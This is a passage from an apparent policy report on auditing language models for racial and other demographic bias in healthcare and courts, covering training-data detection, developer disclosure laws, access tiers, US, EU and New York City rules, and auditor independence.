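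Detecting whether a text was in the pretraining data is even harder. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several tests on the Pythia models, whose training text is public. In most settings, the tests did barely better than guessing. Most passages in an enormous training set are used only once or a few times, so each leaves little trace in the model, and many texts from outside the set closely resemble texts within it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models, a method that needs much more computation, but the AUC was still below 0.7 in realistic conditions.

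An auditor may not know the test's false-positive rate. Measuring it requires texts that are known to be absent from the training data but are otherwise similar to the suspected ones. Auditors can use text written after the model's training ended, but the test may then detect only that this text is newer. Duan and colleagues traced some apparent successes to this mistake.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test whether a model trained on a published dataset without access to its training data. The order of cases in such a dataset is usually arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file should not favour that order. The auditor computes the probability that the model assigns to the whole set in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the order is arbitrary and the model has not trained on the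 file, the published order will have the highest probability only one time in a hundred. The method worked on models with as few as 1.4 billion weights and on sets of 1,000 cases that appeared only a few times in training. It requires token probabilities, and it would miss a set that the developer had shuffled before training.

### Prompting for memorised text

An auditor can also give a model the opening of a document and check whether the model continues it word for word. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, because it is very unlikely to produce several unusual sentences by chance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, which they confirmed by finding the same passages on the web.

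If an auditor cannot get a model to reproduce a text, that is only weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the open model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data, so a passage it could not reproduce might still have been in that data. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times, so an auditor might recover a famous judgment or a widely copied clinical guideline, but probably not a single patient's notes. Commercial services may also block long quotations. Most importantly, recovered passages are a skewed sample of the training data, so they cannot show how often a group appeared in it or how that group was portrayed.

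### Comparison with fully open models

If a closed model recommends fewer scans for poor patients, the auditor can run the same test on a model with public data, such as OLMo or the Swiss model Apertus. If the open model has the same gap, the auditor can search its training text for a likely cause with the counting and attribution methods described earlier. The closed model may have learned from similar web pages.

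This produces a hypothesis, and nobody seems to have measured how often such hypotheses are right. The same gap can have different causes in different models. A developer's later training can also remove a bias or add one, as the OLMo hiring results showed. Some of the training data may have no public counterpart. OpenAI generated part of GPT-6 Astra's with its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6, so a bias could pass from one model to the next through text that never appeared on the web.

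A model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can provide evidence about the mix of languages in the training data. Developers commonly build it by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent fragments in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects how common each pair was. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used that order to estimate that 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. But the tokenizer's sample may differ from the model's own training data, and the language of a text is only a rough indication of who wrote it or whom it describes. The estimate would not reveal, for example, how much of the English text was by or about Black patients.

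### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The score fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

Thirty-four of the index's indicators concern the resources behind a model, mainly its data and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of these, and Mistral met none. Anthropic described Claude 4's data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet" plus several kinds of private data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. The index has indicators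 for the mix of languages and subjects, but none for the demographic groups the data cover.

Wan and colleagues scored models from early 2025, and the law has changed since then. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers the amount of each kind of data, large public datasets, private data, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data, and the removal of illegal content. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

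Compliance was slow. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Of the five summaries they did find, they graded the Swiss consortium's for Apertus highest and Microsoft's for Phi-4 lowest. Microsoft had answered the form's question about the use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

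The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Many more summaries have now appeared. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally kept by the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that the group believes should have one but don't. GPT-6 Astra's summary gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

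The summaries contain little that an auditor could search or count. AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which of its many dated versions they had used. If they did, an auditor could download the same pages but could not reproduce the developer's filtering.

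OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the form's top band, which has no upper limit, and names one dataset, Common Crawl. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, including "legal and government resources", but names no court, legal database, medical journal or hospital. It describes the data as multilingual with strong English coverage, and gives no information on race, sex, age or income. Similarly, AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Common Crawl is the only dataset Anthropic describes in its *Claude Opus 5 Training Data Summary* (2026).

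WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) lists "language and demographic coverage" among the items on the form, but a developer can evidently complete it without any demographic figures. SpeakLeash, a Polish open collaboration, came closer to describing coverage than the large companies did. In an optional comment, it said that the data for its Bielik model included Polish and EU legal and administrative sources, and Wikipedia pages in the regional languages Silesian and Kashubian. But like many vendors of legal and clinical tools, SpeakLeash fine-tuned another developer's model, in this case Mistral's, and its description of the text it added does not reveal what the original model was trained on.

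California's training-data law has produced even less. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI for public use there have had to publish a "high-level" summary covering 12 categories of information. The law neither defines "high-level" nor explicitly protects trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). It also sets no specific penalty, according to Davis+Gilbert, another law firm. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its models in five short paragraphs and names no dataset. Anthropic's summary is longer and more structured, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). But PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both companies stopped well short of detailing individual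 datasets.

Neither law was mainly aimed at bias. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summaries will help rightsholders find out what content a developer used. Unlike a novelist checking whether a developer copied a particular book, a bias auditor needs to know what large numbers of documents have in common.

### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers have reasonable grounds for withholding the data itself. They spend heavily on choosing and cleaning it, and a rival could copy their choices without that expense. Training text may include personal information, as OpenAI acknowledges in its California summary, so publishing it could expose people without their consent. Contracts with publishers may forbid disclosure. A list of trusted websites would also help anyone who wanted to plant misleading text in the next model's training data.

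Copyright gives developers a more self-interested but strong reason not to disclose their training data, since a detailed list of sources would show who could sue them. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled a single case with authors for $1.5 billion.

These reasons are weaker for withholding totals. A developer could publish the share of its text that is medical, or how often each disease appears near each group's name, without releasing a single page. Such counts are imperfect, since web pages rarely identify their writers' race or income, but they would give auditors far more information than they have now. IBM met all 34 of the index's indicators on resources, so a commercial developer can disclose much more than IBM's competitors do. Even so, AI Accountability Lab could not find an EU summary for IBM's Granite 4.1 or 4.2.

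### Models that change without notice

The results of even a well-designed paired test can go out of date within weeks. Hospitals and law firms often use a model through the developer's servers, and the developer can replace it, adjust its safeguards or compress it to save money. Young and Matthews complain that most clinical audits are tied to "an unversioned endpoint", meaning a web address whose underlying model may change.

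Such changes can be large. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Different companies may also serve different versions of the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights and found that 11 gave measurably different answers. This check needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have if the model is closed.

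Sometimes a model other than the one being audited answers the prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tested Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks instead, most of them science questions. If one version of a medical case triggered the switch and the other did not, a paired test would compare two different models. An auditor should therefore record which model produced each answer, but keep the substituted answers in the main result if real users would also receive them.

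Safeguards can change just as quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and a correction dated 11 June refers to the "initial version" of one set of safeguards.

Some developers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, which helps while those versions remain available. Otherwise the auditor has to repeat the test. A weekly run of 1,000 pairs would probably detect a gap that had grown from 2 points to 10, but not from 2 to 4.

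### Other limits on outside testing

Terms of use often forbid reverse engineering, automated collection of answers or attempts to get around safeguards. An auditor who sends thousands of near-identical cases, or prompts the model for memorised text, may lose the account before the audit is finished. The results also apply to ordinary users only if the auditor receives the same system they do, which an outsider usually can't confirm.

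Confidentiality duties limit the use of real cases in audits. A hospital generally needs a legal basis and a contract before it sends identifiable records to an outside company's model, and a court may have sealed files on children or victims. Removing names helps, but a rare illness or an unusual crime can still identify someone. A hospital can avoid sending records out by running an open-weight model on its own computers, which is one reason Young and Matthews give for hospitals' growing use of such models. Auditors of a closed model often have to use invented cases instead.

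Querying the model can be cheap. At $5 per million tokens, 40,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $400, although long reasoning could multiply that several times. Expert time costs more, since a clinician who spent ten minutes checking each of 1,000 cases would need 167 hours.

### Tiers of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for giving auditors more in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish several tiers, which would add different things to a bias audit:

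| Tier | What the auditor gets | What it would reveal about bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | The model's answers | Whether matched cases get different decisions |
| **Grey-box** | Some internal numbers, such as token probabilities | Shifts too small to change a decision, and better evidence that test cases were in the data |
| **White-box** | Weights and internal activity | Where the model encodes race or sex, and what happens when the auditor alters it |
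| **Outside-the-box** | Training data, documentation, code and internal test results | Which data probably caused a gap, whether test cases were in the data, and which groups were scarce |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can miss faults and do little to help auditors explain the ones they find. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and fine-tune the model to reveal hidden behaviour.

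*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum, because it balances the auditor's needs against trade secrets and privacy, and suggests deciding case by case how much more to grant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) goes further and calls for deep, secure access to companies' non-public information, though it covers safety and security rather than bias.

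For bias, the experiments on models' internals support a different order of priorities from the tiers. Switching off race-related features barely changed the results on realistic clinical tasks, whereas token probabilities revealed a bias that flips barely showed. Token probabilities are also much easier to provide than weights. An auditor with the complete weights but no training data still could not answer most of the questions about causes and missing groups. After token probabilities, the most useful addition would usually be the training data, starting with the fine-tuning examples.

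### Supervised access and contracts

A developer can let auditors study the data without giving them a copy. The auditors work on the developer's premises or on a locked-down computer, run searches and counts, and take away only the results. They could look for the test cases, count the documents that mention a disease alongside each group, and read a random sample. They could not easily confirm that the developer had supplied all the data, and a developer with the right to approve the results might withhold embarrassing ones. A contract could limit that right to removing personal information and trade secrets.

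Copyright lawsuits have already given outsiders access to undisclosed training data. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times told a court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines it provided. They said OpenAI's engineers had then erased the search results stored on one machine, and could restore the files but not their names and folders. The lawyers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspaper's side had requested. Whichever account is right, auditors who work on a developer's machines need their own record of what they searched and found.

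Hospitals and courts can ask for access before they buy a tool. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors and offers sample contract clauses. A buyer could require a fixed model version, notice of changes, the fine-tuning examples, and permission for an outside auditor to test the tool and publish the results. However, a small clinic has less bargaining power than a hospital chain, and a vendor that never received the pretraining data cannot provide them.

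### Legal protection for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules, or suspend their accounts. Wan and colleagues now include such a policy among the index's indicators. Such a promise would let more people run paired tests and publish unwelcome results without the developer's permission, though it would not by itself reveal anything hidden.

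American researchers have some protection from prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job sites for racial discrimination with fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the main computer-hacking statute. The decision does not bind other courts, and companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract.

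### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptography could let a developer prove certain facts about a model without revealing it. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights that would no longer match if anyone altered them. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each answer, which anyone can check to confirm that the committed model produced that answer. If ordinary users also received these proofs, an auditor could confirm that they had been using the same model the auditor had tested.

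The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, a test of 1,000 pairs with one-word answers, which requires 2,000 passes, would take up to 500 hours, and leading models are far larger. Using a processor that can certify which software it is running requires less computing, but the auditor then has to trust the manufacturer.

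A developer could also cryptographically commit to its training data and prove that it trained the model on them. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this for recommendation systems and image classifiers, which are much smaller than current language models. An auditor could then request proven counts from the data without anyone outside the company seeing them. But this works only for questions written as exact calculations. For example, a proof could establish how many documents contain both "sickle cell" and "drug-seeking", but not how many of them endorse the suspicion and how many criticise it.

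## What laws require and what past audits delivered

Contracts and cryptographic proofs help only if a developer or buyer agrees to an audit. A law can require one, but few laws do so for hospitals and almost none for courts. These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do about bias | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US health anti-discrimination rule** | Hospitals, clinicians and insurers with federal health funding | Look for tools that use race, sex, age or similar attributes, and reduce the risk of discrimination | The health department's civil rights office | Nothing routinely |
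| **US health-record software rule** | Developers of certified software, until 28 December 2026 | Describe each predictive tool's data, validation and fairness checks | Certification bodies | Little, since the descriptions go to hospitals |
| **Colorado's AI law** | Developers and users of decision tools, from January 2027 | Give notice, keep records and offer human review, but no bias test | The state attorney general | Notices to the people affected |
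| **EU AI Act** | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Examine their data for bias and correct it | Often the developer itself | A register of systems, without test results |
| **New York City's hiring law** | Employers, since July 2023 | Commission a bias audit every year | An outside auditor, then a city agency | A summary of the results |

Only the New York City law requires an outside bias audit with published results, and it applies to hiring.

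### Federal rules in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on "patient care decision support tools" that has applied since 1 May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including language models and paper flowcharts. The rule binds hospitals, other providers and health insurers, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. It generally does not bind companies that only develop the tools.

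*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the organisations it covers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any protected attribute and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule does not prescribe a test, set a maximum gap between groups or require anyone to publish a result.

The duty to search covers only tools that use protected attributes as inputs, though the general ban on discrimination still applies to other tools. This is a weakness because a tool can be racially biased without using race as an input. The hospital score that predicted cost was one such tool. Language models that read whole case notes will rarely be exempt from the duty, since the notes nearly always give the patient's age and sex.

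In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's provisions that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity, and in June 2026 HHS announced that it would not enforce them or investigate violations, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The duty on decision tools remained in the regulations, but a hospital now has less legal reason to check for biases like those the Mount Sinai researchers found against transgender patients.

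Since January 2025, a separate rule has required certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to show users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. They include who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer tried to make it fair. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. HHS's health-technology office, ONC, abolished both requirements in October 2026, in a rule known as HTI-5. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress.

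Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the anti-discrimination rule. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. A large majority of public comments opposed dropping the descriptions. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, which seems a better argument than the office's. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. A hospital can still ask for the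 same 31 facts in its contract, but it now has to negotiate for them.

The federal government has also retreated from enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule or tool burdens one group more without adequate justification. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Department of Justice deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

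Neither step changed a statute, so job applicants can still sue employers over disparate impact, a right Congress wrote into employment law in 1991. Patients have less recourse. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court barred private lawsuits over disparate impact under Title VI, and some courts have applied the same limit to racial claims under Section 1557, so the government may be the only party able to bring such a case.

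The retreat weakens the legal force of error-rate comparisons more than that of paired tests. A tool that changes its advice when only the patient's stated race changes appears to treat patients differently by race, which remains illegal. A hospital could argue that it never intended this, but that would be much less convincing if it had kept using the tool after an audit revealed the difference.

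### State laws

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

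The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. The law applies when a tool materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, insurance or healthcare, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The new list omits legal services, which the 2024 law covered. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the new law makes special accommodations for organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law and voids contract clauses in which one party agrees to cover the cost of the other's discrimination. A vendor could therefore no longer shift that cost to a hospital, so the vendor has some reason to test its tool even though the law does not require it.

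Other states have regulated particular uses. Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, bars insurers from using discriminatory software when they decide whether care is medically necessary. It lets state regulators inspect the software used in these decisions but does not require a published bias audit.

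In July 2025, California's Judicial Council also adopted Rule 10.430, which requires every state court that allows generative AI to have a policy that prohibits using it to discriminate unlawfully. The rule does not specify how a court should check its software for such discrimination.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include tools that help courts research facts or law, or apply the law to a case, and tools that triage emergency patients. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Research tools used by lawyers and legal chatbots for the public are not on the high-risk list.

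Developers of these systems must examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or correct them. They must also describe in their technical documents how they measured potentially discriminatory effects. A vendor that builds on another company's closed model can probably examine only the data it added.

For court and emergency-triage tools, the developer itself certifies that it has met these requirements. National authorities can demand the documents later. The developer must enter the system in a public register but does not have to publish its bias tests. Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act only encourages them to involve the affected groups "where appropriate".

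None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but less than two weeks earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as a court's drafting tool, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

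European data-protection law restricts the use of information about a person's ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, even to find out whether a system discriminates. But the European Union's *Art. 4a AI Act* lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. In January 2026, while the EU was considering a broader permission, its data-protection bodies advised keeping the "strictly necessary" limit, according to the National Law Review.

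Auditors need this permission to compare error rates by ethnicity, because they have to know the ethnicity of real patients or defendants. They rarely need it for a paired test, which can usually use invented patients. Age and sex are not specially protected categories, so auditors can compare results by either under the ordinary data-protection rules.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the longest-running test of mandatory bias audits. Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine them every year, publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants:

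| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| **Asian** | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.95 |
| **Hispanic** | 100 | 33 | 33% | 0.83 |
| **Black** | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |

The auditor makes the same calculation for men and women, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not cover age or disability.

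Since 1978, American federal agencies have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city set no minimum ratio, so this employer could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The auditor does not have to report uncertainty either. If the tool had assessed only 20 Black applicants and selected six, the ratio would still be 0.75, but it could easily be due to chance.

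For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but the researchers suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios, since those with worse results could decide that the law did not apply to them.

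In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases.

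The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. So far there is good evidence that the earlier law produced few public audits, but little evidence about whether it made hiring fairer.

### Lessons for hospitals and courts

The exemption for tools that only inform a human decision would be a much bigger loophole in hospitals and courts, where a person officially makes almost every important decision. If a similar law let each court decide whether its drafting tool "substantially assists" the judge, many courts would probably conclude that it does not. A better law would list the covered uses, such as triage or drafting judgments, and apply whether or not a person signs the result.

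The impact ratio would often mislead. The hospital score that predicted cost selected Black patients about 1.5 times as often as white patients, so a New York-style audit would have reported a ratio of about 0.65 for white patients, suggesting bias against them rather than against Black patients.

The ratio can also be identical for an accurate tool and a poor one. In the earlier example of risk scores, the tool labelled 500 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B as likely to reoffend. If a low-risk label counts as being selected, the selection rates are 50% and 80%, and group A's impact ratio is 0.63. A tool that predicted perfectly would also label 500 and 200 people high-risk and get the same ratio, although the first tool wrongly labelled 210 people high-risk. Hospitals and courts need tests that take account of which patients were ill or which defendants reoffended.

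In Medicare's WISeR pilot, by contrast, the government checked its contractors directly. In the first three months it sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, according to Nonalgorithmic. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and human clinicians then approved 22 of every 38 that remained, bringing the total to 84%. These figures cover all patients together, so they don't measure bias between groups. But a regulator that already collects such records could compare these later approvals by age, sex or race with little extra work. The government did not publish its findings, which came out only through the Electronic Frontier Foundation's lawsuit.

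### Voluntary schemes and company auditors

American hospitals can also follow voluntary standards. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, issued guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Its seven elements include bias assessment, quality monitoring and staff training. The two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. The guidance covers how a hospital manages its AI, so a hospital could follow it and still have a biased tool.

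Runquist builds on the coalition's earlier blueprint by adding a checklist to use before buying software and a less demanding version for small hospitals. These materials help hospitals that already want to test, but other hospitals can ignore them, and patients may never learn whether their own hospital tests.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The agreement concerns safety teams and internal controls, and the reported terms do not mention demographic bias. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the government could still add bias to them, but its position on disparate impact makes that unlikely. Even if it did, an audit of a developer's general model would not cover a hospital's version with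 different instructions and added training.

### Whether to make audits mandatory

The best argument for requiring audits is that civil rights enforcement still relies largely on individual complaints, while the harm from an algorithm often appears only across a population. *FairCare Verification* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, points out this gap and proposes that the government use existing powers and contracts to require that teams led by nurses audit the AI used in Medicaid.

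Voluntary auditing also gives hospitals a reason not to check for bias. An audit that finds bias creates evidence that a patient's lawyer could use, whereas a hospital that never audits can say it did not know. Making audits mandatory would remove this incentive.

Cost is a reasonable objection, especially for small clinics, which may struggle to pay for the experts' time. A vendor could pay for one audit and share it with hundreds of customers, so the cost per customer would be small. Each hospital would still need a shorter check of its own configuration.

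A more serious objection is that organisations may do the minimum and then use the audit as proof of fairness. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering", where an institution makes a political choice about what to predict and a technical audit then gives that choice authority. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and whether people can contest a decision. The question about the objective would have been the most useful for the hospital score, because someone would have had to defend predicting cost instead of illness. An auditor could still accept a poor defence, so these questions work best alongside measurements.

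### Who pays the auditor

New York City's rules bar an auditor who helped build, sell or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who reports a bad ratio may not get next year's work.

The best evidence on audits paid for by the audited company comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a set fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. Auditors chosen by the factories systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.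 The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Bias audits leave more room for judgement than emissions audits do, because the auditor chooses the cases, the cue and the statistics, and this probably makes the conflict of interest worse. A health regulator could copy the whole arrangement by charging every vendor a fee, assigning auditors itself and having a second team rerun a sample of the cases.

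### Whether unequal outcomes show discrimination

Even when auditors are honest, people disagree about what a gap between groups proves. American law on disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that either was closely related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled this illegal without requiring proof that the company had meant to discriminate.

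Supporters of this approach argue that intent is hard to prove and often irrelevant. The argument is particularly strong for software, which has no motives. The hospital score denied Black patients care whether or not anyone meant them harm.

Opponents reply that groups differ in many relevant ways, so unequal outcomes are weak evidence of unfair treatment. They also argue that fear of lawsuits pushes organisations to balance their results by race, which is itself discrimination. This is the main complaint in Executive Order 14281, and *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives it some support. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination. A hospital that set a lower cut-off for Black patients to close a gap could face a similar claim.

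The two sides disagree less than it seems, because American employment law does not treat an unequal outcome as sufficient proof of discrimination. If a worker shows that a practice causes a disparity, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served the same purpose with less disparity.

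An auditor can apply the same reasoning to a medical tool, whatever the courts decide about liability. There is a good defence for a triage tool that sends older people to hospital more often if they are more often in danger. The hospital score would have failed this test, because its manufacturer found that predicting a different target removed most of the bias without giving the score any information about race.

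## How an independent audit would be carried out

Few of these laws and voluntary schemes specify a test, so an auditor has to put one together from published frameworks and experiments.

### What the published frameworks cover

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides an audit into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model, including its procedures, its training records and who is accountable for failures. A model audit tests the general model before release for qualities such as truthfulness, and reviews its training data. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including its purpose and its effects on people. Each layer uses the results of the others, so someone auditing a hospital's tool would check whether the hospital had accounted for the weaknesses found in the model audit.

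Mökander and colleagues leave discrimination mainly to the application audit, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country. This fits the evidence that a model can be fair in medicine and unfair in law. But they would require the first two audits and use application audits more selectively, which is the wrong priority for hospitals and courts. They do not address who should carry out the audits or how to ensure that anyone acts on the results. Their approach also depends on the developer's cooperation, which outsiders often lack.

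A five-step framework in *npj Digital Medicine* (2025) is closer to what a hospital needs. Auditors first consult the people with a stake in the tool, then adapt the evaluation to the local patients and test the model on realistic clinical scenarios. Chen and Alsentzer argue in *NEJM AI* (2025) that traditional audits are poorly suited to tools that read and write free text. They offer guidelines for classifying and detecting bias, and apply them to mental-health chatbots and software that drafts replies to patients' messages, both of which are already in use. Both frameworks are for healthcare, so a court would have to adapt them.

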